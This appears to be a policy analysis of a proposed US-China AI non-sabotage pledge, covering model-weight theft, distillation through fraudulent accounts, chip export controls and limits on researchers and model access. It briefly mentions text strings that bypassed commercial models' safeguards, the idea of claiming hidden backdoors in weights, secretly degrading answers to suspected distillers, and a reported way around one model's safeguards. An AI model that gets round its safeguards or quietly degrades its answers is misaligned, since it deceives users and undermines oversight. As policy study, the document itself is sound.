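This is a better argument, but it doesn't make the theft itself sabotage. After a Soviet pilot flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976, American experts took it apart, partly to learn how to defeat it, and that was ordinary intelligence work. The attacker would still need a way to feed the harmful input to the model in use. Theft also isn't always necessary. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used freely available models to find strings of text that also bypassed the safeguards of closed commercial models.

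The thief's access to the developer's computers may be more worrying than the stolen copy, because someone who can read the weights may also be able to change them. The developer can check a finished model for changes by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code derived from the whole file, and comparing it with one saved earlier. If even one number in the file has changed, the codes will almost certainly differ. This check is much less useful during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly. A developer that finds an intruder halfway through a run may therefore be unable to tell whether the intruder only copied the weights or also sabotaged them.

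### Deterring theft

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to protect AI systems. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. It was not among their ten most cost-effective priorities, which favored shared resources and common procedures. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, but a deterrence strategy is mainly a job for governments.

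To punish theft, the United States would need penalties that a pledge allows. If it threatened to sabotage Chinese training runs, it would be threatening to break its own promise. It could instead bring indictments, as it did in 2014, or threaten sanctions, as it did in 2015.

Developers can also make theft harder, and the size of the file helps them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. If the servers that hold them can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying everything would take

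8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds,

or a little over nine days, which gives the developer time to notice. An employee with a hard drive would not have to wait. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also gave high marks to tamper-resistant hardware modules for storing weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief would be afraid to rely on a stolen model. Non-sabotage pledges need not forbid this, since the company never meant the thief to have the model. But honest customers might also be afraid to rely on the model.

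### Distillation and the charges against Chinese developers

The main public dispute of 2026 concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model. They translated the answers, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They did not need o1's weights, but a model trained this way does not gain all the abilities of the original.

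In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 such accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within a day.

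Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Its post does not include those records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three developers and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips.

The U.S. government made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Accuses China of 'Industrial-Scale' AI theft*.

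In September NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies. The advisory describes distillation as the core of their strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It names the American models and the skills that each company allegedly copied, but some of the details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself says R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1, but they do not say so.

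China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) reports that Moonshot separately denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design.

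The two governments are closer in private than in public, if one U.S. official's account is right. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, Reuters reported. They made no concrete commitments. Washington had accused the companies but by mid-October had not put them on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods to listed firms, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

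### Whether terms of service belong in a pledge

The 2015 promise would probably not cover distillation even if every American charge were true. The commercial motive is clear, but the promise applies only to theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports, and "likely awareness" falls short of that. Reuters found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that is not the same as supporting fraud against Anthropic. It is also disputed whether distillation is theft. Reuters describes it as not illegal, and the main complaint in the advisory is that the companies broke the terms of use.

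Terms of use are a poor basis for a promise between states because the developer writes them and can change them at any time. If breaking them violated the pledge, an American company could turn its Chinese customers' ordinary work into an international incident by adding a line to its terms, and a Chinese company could do the same to Americans. There is also no natural point at which asking a model questions becomes copying it. Jiao Tong's researchers used about 5,000 answers, whereas Anthropic complains of 16 million exchanges, and a negotiator could set the limit almost anywhere in between.

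The fake accounts are a stronger ground for complaint because they involve deception whatever the terms say. But fraud by companies is a matter for the police, so it would fit better under another part of the 2015 agreement, in which each side promised to cooperate with the other's requests to investigate cybercrime. What the Chinese officials reportedly said in Chengdu also suggests this. If a state's own hackers took over a developer's accounts or got into its servers, that would be intrusion, unlike asking a model questions.

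Some defenses against distillation resemble sabotage more than distillation itself does. The joint advisory recommends that American developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copying less useful. A Chinese developer would then train on data that an American developer had secretly degraded with the U.S. government's encouragement. The fast16 malware also gave its victims false results, but it did so by tampering with their computers, whereas an AI developer changes only its own answers, which the distiller chooses to collect.

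A pledge should probably let a developer give worse answers to accounts it suspects of distillation, with some limits. The developer could disclose in its terms that suspected accounts may get worse answers. That would make the defect a disclosed one, like the H20's reduced speed, and give honest customers some warning that they might get bad answers by mistake. Hiding code in an answer to damage the distiller's computers would be sabotage, and the terms of use could not excuse it.

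### A separate clause on weights

| Act | Means | Effect | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights without consent | Met | Not met, because the owner's model still works | Not met if the thief wants the model for itself | Partly met if the owner's country relies on the model |
| Distillation through false accounts | Disputed, because the developer supplied the answers | Not met | Not met | Not met |
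| Worse answers for suspected distillers | Not met | Met if the student model suffers | Disputed, because the developer is also protecting its product | Not met |

Drafters could include the copying of weights in the pledge's definition of sabotage. This would be simple, but the whole pledge would then depend on the part that governments are most likely to break. If American investigators found that Chinese hackers had copied a model, Washington could declare the pledge void and start damaging Chinese training runs, even though the copying had damaged nothing.

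A separate clause could avoid this:

> Neither government will, by any method or for any purpose, copy the unpublished model weights of the other side's AI developers without the owner's consent, or knowingly help anyone else do so. A breach of this clause does not release the other state from the rest of the pledge.

The words "whatever the copy is for" remove the question of purpose, which made the 2015 promise so hard to judge. An investigator would have to show that a government took the file, but not what it meant to do with it. "Whatever the method" covers copying by bribed or threatened employees. Spies could still read research notes, test results and messages, so each side could keep following the other's progress. The clause does not cover distillation, because the student model is trained on another model's answers and never receives a copy of its weights.

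Proving a breach would remain difficult. A company that sells a stolen model may expose the theft, because customers can compare the model's answers with those of the original, but an intelligence agency that keeps the model to itself may never be caught.

China would also have little reason to agree. Its developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the clause would mostly protect American companies, and Beijing would want something in return. Washington would have to stop copying any unpublished models that Chinese developers build for the army, and the NSA would want to examine those models. An exception for military models would satisfy the NSA, but it would bring back the 2015 problem, since either government could call any leading model military. If the two sides cannot agree on the clause, they could leave it out and still ban sabotage. American developers would then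 have to treat the theft of weights like any other spying and rely on better security, indictments and sanctions.

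## U.S. chip export controls since October 2022

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and China calls this containment. Even if the two governments agreed on every clause about hacking, tampering and theft, they could still disagree about whether a restraint pledge covers export controls.

### How the controls work

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, which require exporters to get a license before sending China any chip above certain performance limits. Under the first rule, BIS reviewed most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It reviewed applications involving factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case.

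The original limits applied only to chips that were fast in two ways. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing by the official in charge of export licensing, puts them at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second figure matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips, which constantly have to share results. BIS now expresses the first figure as a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

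TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

The 2022 limit was therefore 300 × 16 = 4,800. Nvidia's A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, scores about 4,990, just over the limit.

The controls also cover goods that no American company makes. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign product made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with them. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the product need not contain any American parts. A chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes on American tools can therefore need an American license. The factory usually complies because it wants to keep buying the tools.

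Another set of limits is meant to keep China from making such chips itself. In 2022 BIS restricted exports of American tools and parts to any Chinese factory able to make processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better, or memory chips above comparable limits. It also restricted the help Americans could give those factories. The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and American pressure had already kept those out of China. Chinese factories can get close to the same result by printing each layer in several passes on older machines, but more chips come out faulty and each good one costs more.

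### From the first rule to the H200

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed just inside the limits. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and the newer H100 with slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from its test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area. BIS argued that without this measure a buyer could combine a larger number of small chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that the change would cover both the A800 and the H800. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reports that BIS also began to require licenses for Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were, so that they could not buy through foreign subsidiaries.

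Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, making it suitable for running trained models. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and additional chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). On the same day it added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List.

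In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too, although it was under the published limits. BIS can do this by telling a company in writing that a particular product needs a license. By August the administration was allowing some sales again. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, and BIS changed its rules to match in January 2026.

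| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | License normally refused since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Allowed, blocked in April 2025, partly allowed from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

By this measure the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the chip that Washington had blocked nine months earlier.

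BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits these sales to chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of any one product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have bought. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. Washington raised tariffs on chips with the same performance when the policy changed, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Trump had said the U.S. government would take a quarter of the proceeds.

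Few H200s reached China, partly because Beijing did not want many. It let a few technology companies buy limited quantities while promoting Chinese chips, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to company figures in Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Some of the shortage in Chinese data centers since January 2026 has therefore resulted from Beijing's decision to limit purchases.

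### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer can train on rented chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data center. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license from anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that rents more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that pool their resources count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the exporter reports them. Shipments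 of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license unless the recipient is American-owned.

The rule applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts renting out more than the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its approval (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators who already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

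It isn't clear that BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had urged Congress to extend its authority to remote access, and Congress has not done so. BIS also, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

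The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere and for the weights of the most capable closed models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the new requirements as more targeted, though WilmerHale notes that their computing power threshold is lower than that of the old exemption for small orders.

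### How much the controls have slowed China

In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a House committee that the chip controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to get. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. He attributed only part of the gap to export controls, because Chinese developers also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

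The strongest evidence that the controls constrain China is how few advanced chips it can make. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) estimates that this is less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors will produce. The figure leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, which plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips this year, but only a very large error could account for a gap of that size. Chan also thinks the main bottleneck is manufacturing, where the limits on equipment apply.

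Market share figures, which seem to point the other way, are less informative because they don't measure how much computing power Chinese data centers have. Chan cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. The two firms must be counting differently, since TrendForce's figures imply that Chinese suppliers already had about two-thirds in 2025. By either count, a Chinese company's share rises when Nvidia leaves the market, even if the company makes no more chips than before.

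Chinese developers have also found ways around the controls. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Those estimates did not account for the November rule. Smuggling is harder to measure, because only failed attempts become public. U.S. officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher,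 claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally go to China. He did not claim that all the chips were in China, and the companies may have rented some of them.

Chan thinks the controls turned China's old ambition to make chips at home into a national emergency program, and that they may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. Bresnick disagrees that this is a reason to relax them. He argues that China chose self-sufficiency more than a decade ago and knows Washington could cut it off again at any time, so it will keep subsidizing its own chips whatever the United States sells. He sees the controls as a "delaying tactic" that gives the U.S. military time.

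Nobody has measured well how much the controls have delayed China, because the delay depends on what Chinese developers would have bought without them and how well they would have used it. The evidence suggests that the controls have probably set China back by months in AI development, and perhaps by more in computing power, but that its developers still follow closely behind those in the United States.

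### A training run that should take 100 days

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 100 days, and assume that its speed is proportional to the computing capacity it has. If D is the planned number of days and s is the share of capacity left, the run takes

D / s days.

| What happens | Share of capacity left | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering removes 20% | 0.8 | 125 days |
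| An attack destroys 30% | 0.7 | About 143 days |
| Export denial leaves the developer 40% short | 0.6 | About 167 days |

If the three acts were judged only by their effects, the export control would rank as the worst. A pledge that forbade any act delaying a run by more than 30 days would allow the tampering and prohibit the refusal to sell.

The percentages are invented, but the formula also works with an estimate from the real dispute. If a quarter of China's computing power is rented abroad and the November rule removed all of it without replacement, work that took 100 days would take about 133. The rule will probably remove much less, since data centers can apply for licenses and smaller customers are under the limit.

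The formula is only a rough guide. Adding chips does not speed up training proportionally when the chips have to wait for one another, and a developer that is short of chips can train a smaller model or use a more efficient method, as many Chinese developers have. A refusal to sell is public, so the developer can plan around it months ahead. If someone secretly tampers with its chips, the developer has no chance to plan and may lose more than the table indicates if it has to repeat the run.

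The bigger problem is that "40% short" has a different baseline in the third case. There, the 100 days are what the developer would have achieved with chips it never had, rather than with its own chips as in the first two cases. A supplier that sold out, raised its prices or served another customer first would leave the same gap, and nobody would call that sabotage. BIS itself requires exporters to put American orders ahead of Chinese ones for the H200, which could delay a Chinese project even without a refusal.

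The test of means separates these cases easily. When an official in Washington denies a license, nobody enters the Chinese data center's systems, and it runs just as it did the day before. The tampering and the attack both involve interfering with the developer's equipment.

### The law on refusing to trade

International law draws a similar line. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States broke customary law by mining Nicaragua's harbors and supporting the contras, an armed rebel group. But the court was "unable to regard" American economic measures, including the total trade embargo President Ronald Reagan imposed in May 1985, as a breach of the customary ban on intervention. It held that a state need not "continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to.

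The United States had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with Nicaragua in 1956, and the court held that the embargo violated it, even though general international law allowed the embargo. Anyone drafting a pledge between the United States and China should worry about a similar result. If a non-sabotage pledge is vaguely worded and legally binding, it could be cited as a specific obligation that turns a lawful refusal to sell into a breach.

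The comparison with chips is imperfect. The court decided the intervention question in a few lines, and its judgments bind only the parties to the case. Reagan's embargo covered nearly all trade, whereas the chip controls cover a small part of it. But the embargo stopped only trade with the United States and left Nicaragua free to buy from other countries, while BIS also restricts what Taiwanese, Dutch and Malaysian companies may sell or rent to China. The judgment does not settle whether a state may restrict foreign companies in this way.

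The United States and China are both bound by the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It forbids most restrictions on exports. China cited the GATT, among other rules, when it opened a WTO case against the chip controls in December 2022 (DS615). The United States agreed to talk but said that national security was not a matter for WTO judges. China could have asked for a panel to hear the case after 60 days, but had not done so two years later.

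The United States defends the controls under Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations. These include war or another "emergency in international relations", and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States argues that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that argument in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels may check whether one of the listed situations exists. Another panel ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs three days before China filed DS615.

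China would gain little from winning a WTO case against the chip controls. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore file an appeal that won't be heard, which leaves the ruling without legal force, as the United States did in a dispute over steel. Since the law gives neither side a usable answer on chip controls, a pledge would have to provide its own.

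### What U.S. officials say the controls are for

On the test of purpose, American officials' own statements point in different directions.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens, and that BIS wanted to restrict China's access for those uses. The controls nevertheless apply to the whole country. BIS defends this by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research and so makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up.

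Kendler gave a broader aim the same month. Citing a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, she told exporters that the United States could no longer be content with a relative advantage in advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". She said the new measures sought to accomplish this, then listed military uses and surveillance. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes staying several generations ahead in chips and AI as the "Sullivan doctrine".

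Later statements are no more consistent. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), a law firm's summary, says the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry, both of which BIS saw as security risks. In 2026 BIS justified H200 sales by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026). For the November rule, BIS again cited threats to national security.

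Keeping AI from a country's army and keeping a lead over that country would justify different controls. A government worried only about the army would try to approve safe civilian buyers, while one that wanted the largest possible lead would have no reason to. But officials may see no conflict between the two aims, since they amount to nearly the same policy if AI is decisive in war.

Analysts disagree about how much of China's AI work is military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building the most advanced Chinese models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that the controls' stated military purpose rests on a misunderstanding. Bresnick replies, in effect, that a civilian model can still end up in military use. Researchers at his center reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found repeated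 references to DeepSeek's models, which the company trained on American hardware. He also grants that many military uses of AI, such as recognizing objects in images, don't need advanced chips. On this evidence, the military purpose is real but cannot alone explain controls this broad.

Read strictly, the test of purpose also has the odd result that the United States would fail it by selling chips as well as by refusing to sell them, because officials had hoped that H20 sales would hold back Huawei.

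### A clause that excludes trade controls

| Act | Means | Effect | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell new chips | Not met | Met, though the size is disputed | Disputed, because officials give several purposes | Not met, because chips already sold keep working |
| Ordering a foreign data center to stop renting to Chinese developers | Not met if the operator ends the rental itself | Met | Disputed | Met for as long as the developer relies on the rental |
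| Disabling chips that a Chinese developer already has | Met | Met | Met if the aim is to delay its work | Already used |

The pledge needs an explicit rule for export controls, because they count as sabotage under the test of effect but not under the test of means. The test of means is better, as it was for covert tampering, because the two sides may never agree on how many chips China would otherwise have bought. A pledge that covered refusals to sell would also make every licensing decision a possible act of sabotage, and the United States would not sign it.

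An exclusion clause could read:

> Nothing in this pledge limits either state's right to refuse, restrict or tax the sale, rental or servicing of goods, software or computing power, or to require the same of companies under its law. This does not permit either state to enter, alter or disable anything that the other's AI projects already have. A state that orders an existing rental to end will first give the customer time to remove its data.

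Under the second sentence, Washington cannot call a remote shut-off an export control. Software that needs a new key every year is a harder case, because a supplier can stop it from working by refusing to send one. BIS already controls the export of some such keys. Withholding a new key is closer to refusing a sale if the customer knew the expiry date when it bought the software, but canceling a key before it expires disables something the customer already has.

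The third sentence deals with rented chips, where the customer owns the half-trained model but not the machines it runs on. If an operator cut off access overnight, the customer could lose weeks of work, much as if someone had deleted it. BIS gave data centers 90 days in November, which suggests that the U.S. government could accept a notice period.

The exclusion would also benefit China, because it would protect Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports on the same terms. China controls most of the world's supply of processed rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment and many weapons need, and has restricted their export in response to American measures. The phrase "companies under its law" would still cause trouble, because the United States applies its law to foreign factories that use American tools. China could insist on limiting the exclusion to companies based in the state that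 imposes the control, but the United States would then lose much of its control over chips made in Taiwan.

If the two governments cannot agree on an exclusion, they could instead say that the pledge is without prejudice to either side's position on export controls. China would not have to accept the controls as legitimate, and the United States would not have to give them up. But a Chinese official could still call the next round of controls sabotage and treat the rest of the pledge as void. To prevent that, the pledge should also say that a trade dispute does not release either state from its promises about hacking, tampering and attack.

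## Restrictions on researchers and on access to models

AI projects need people as well as chips, and the October 2022 chip rules restricted both. Since then, the United States and China have limited where researchers may work and travel, and which foreigners may use AI models. Other governments have bribed a rival's technicians or killed its scientists. A ban on altering a rival's data, software and hardware would cover some of the bribery, but it wouldn't cover the killings because it doesn't mention people.

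### What governments tell their own people

Under the 2022 rule, a "U.S. person" needs a license to ship or service equipment that helps a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the equipment has nothing American in it. The term covers citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, as well as American companies. American law already barred U.S. persons from supporting foreign nuclear and missile programs, but generally only if they knew what their work was for. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion policy made it harder to know this, so the new rule applies even to those who don't know what their work is for.

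Fortune (2022) reported that these were the first export controls on China to apply to people as well as companies, and cited an estimate that they could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. BIS expected the main provision to add only five license applications a year. Both figures could be right, since few people apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

The rule affected Chinese chipmakers within weeks. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research suspended their dealings with the memory-chip maker YMTC, according to RSIS (2022). YMTC asked its American employees to leave, and a Chinese chip executive quoted in TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* described the choice as one between citizenship and a job. Evertiq reported that 43 Americans held top posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them could keep their posts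 by changing citizenship, as Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, eventually did.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this rule alone slowed Chinese chipmaking. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. As with AI chips, part of that rise may just reflect foreign suppliers leaving. Losing the engineers who serviced foreign machines probably hurt more than losing executives.

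China restricts its researchers' travel. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 selected staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials select people more for their importance to the country than for their rank. In September they began requiring approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

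Formal rules followed on September 15, allowing the State Council, China's cabinet, to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger national industrial or technological security. These bans have no fixed time limit, and officials need not notify the person if doing so might affect national security (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*).

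The travel limits mainly deny American companies recruits and information. Their effect is unknown, and they could backfire by persuading ambitious engineers to emigrate before they are important enough to need permission. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, though most of that fall must have come before the 2026 limits.

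### Foreigners at home

A proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. No one knows how many of them would have returned to work on Chinese AI, or how much worse their training was elsewhere.

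In June 2026 the US government applied a similar restriction to the use of AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards against its use for hacking. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

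In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order had two legal grounds. One was the Commerce Department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other was a regulation that lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a license for exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced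 AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

Lawyers also doubted that a model's answer to a foreigner's question is an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. The department might have replied that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from the program to its source code. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23.

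The suspension lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

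The suspension probably did very little harm to Chinese developers, though no estimate has been published. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, Fable had been public for three days, and anyone who had reached it through a reseller could switch to another American model. The known harm was to others. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber work suffered, and more than 100 security researchers complained that the order was obstructing their work.

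China is also restricting access to models. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and that the country is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users.

### Whether border control can be sabotage

States usually defend visa refusals by saying that they may always control their own borders. International law mostly supports this, since foreigners have no general right to enter another country. A Chinese official could accept that defense for individual refusals but argue that turning away thousands of applicants from a single country, all in strategic fields, is a way of holding that country back.

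The reply may well be right about the motive, but a student who can't get into Stanford can study in Beijing or Singapore, and the Chinese laboratory that hopes to hire her keeps all its existing staff and equipment. Drafters would also have to decide how many refusals amount to mass denial. If they settled on a number, Washington could ask why Chinese travel limits, which keep researchers away from American employers, were any different.

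Pressure on foreigners can also help their home country. In 1950 U.S. authorities accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, of being a Communist and kept him from leaving for five years. They then let him go to China, where he led its missile program. Departures of Chinese scientists from the United States accelerated by 75% after the Justice Department began the China Initiative against technology theft in 2018, according to ICAS, a Washington think tank. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of the increase.

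The Chinese reply is stronger when a government cuts off something that a foreign project already uses. A company that had built its product on Fable would have lost access to Fable overnight. As with the sudden end of a chip rental, a pledge could require that users get time to retrieve their data. It should not require that they can keep using the model during that time, because a government that thinks attackers are using a model to find software flaws won't agree to wait 90 days.

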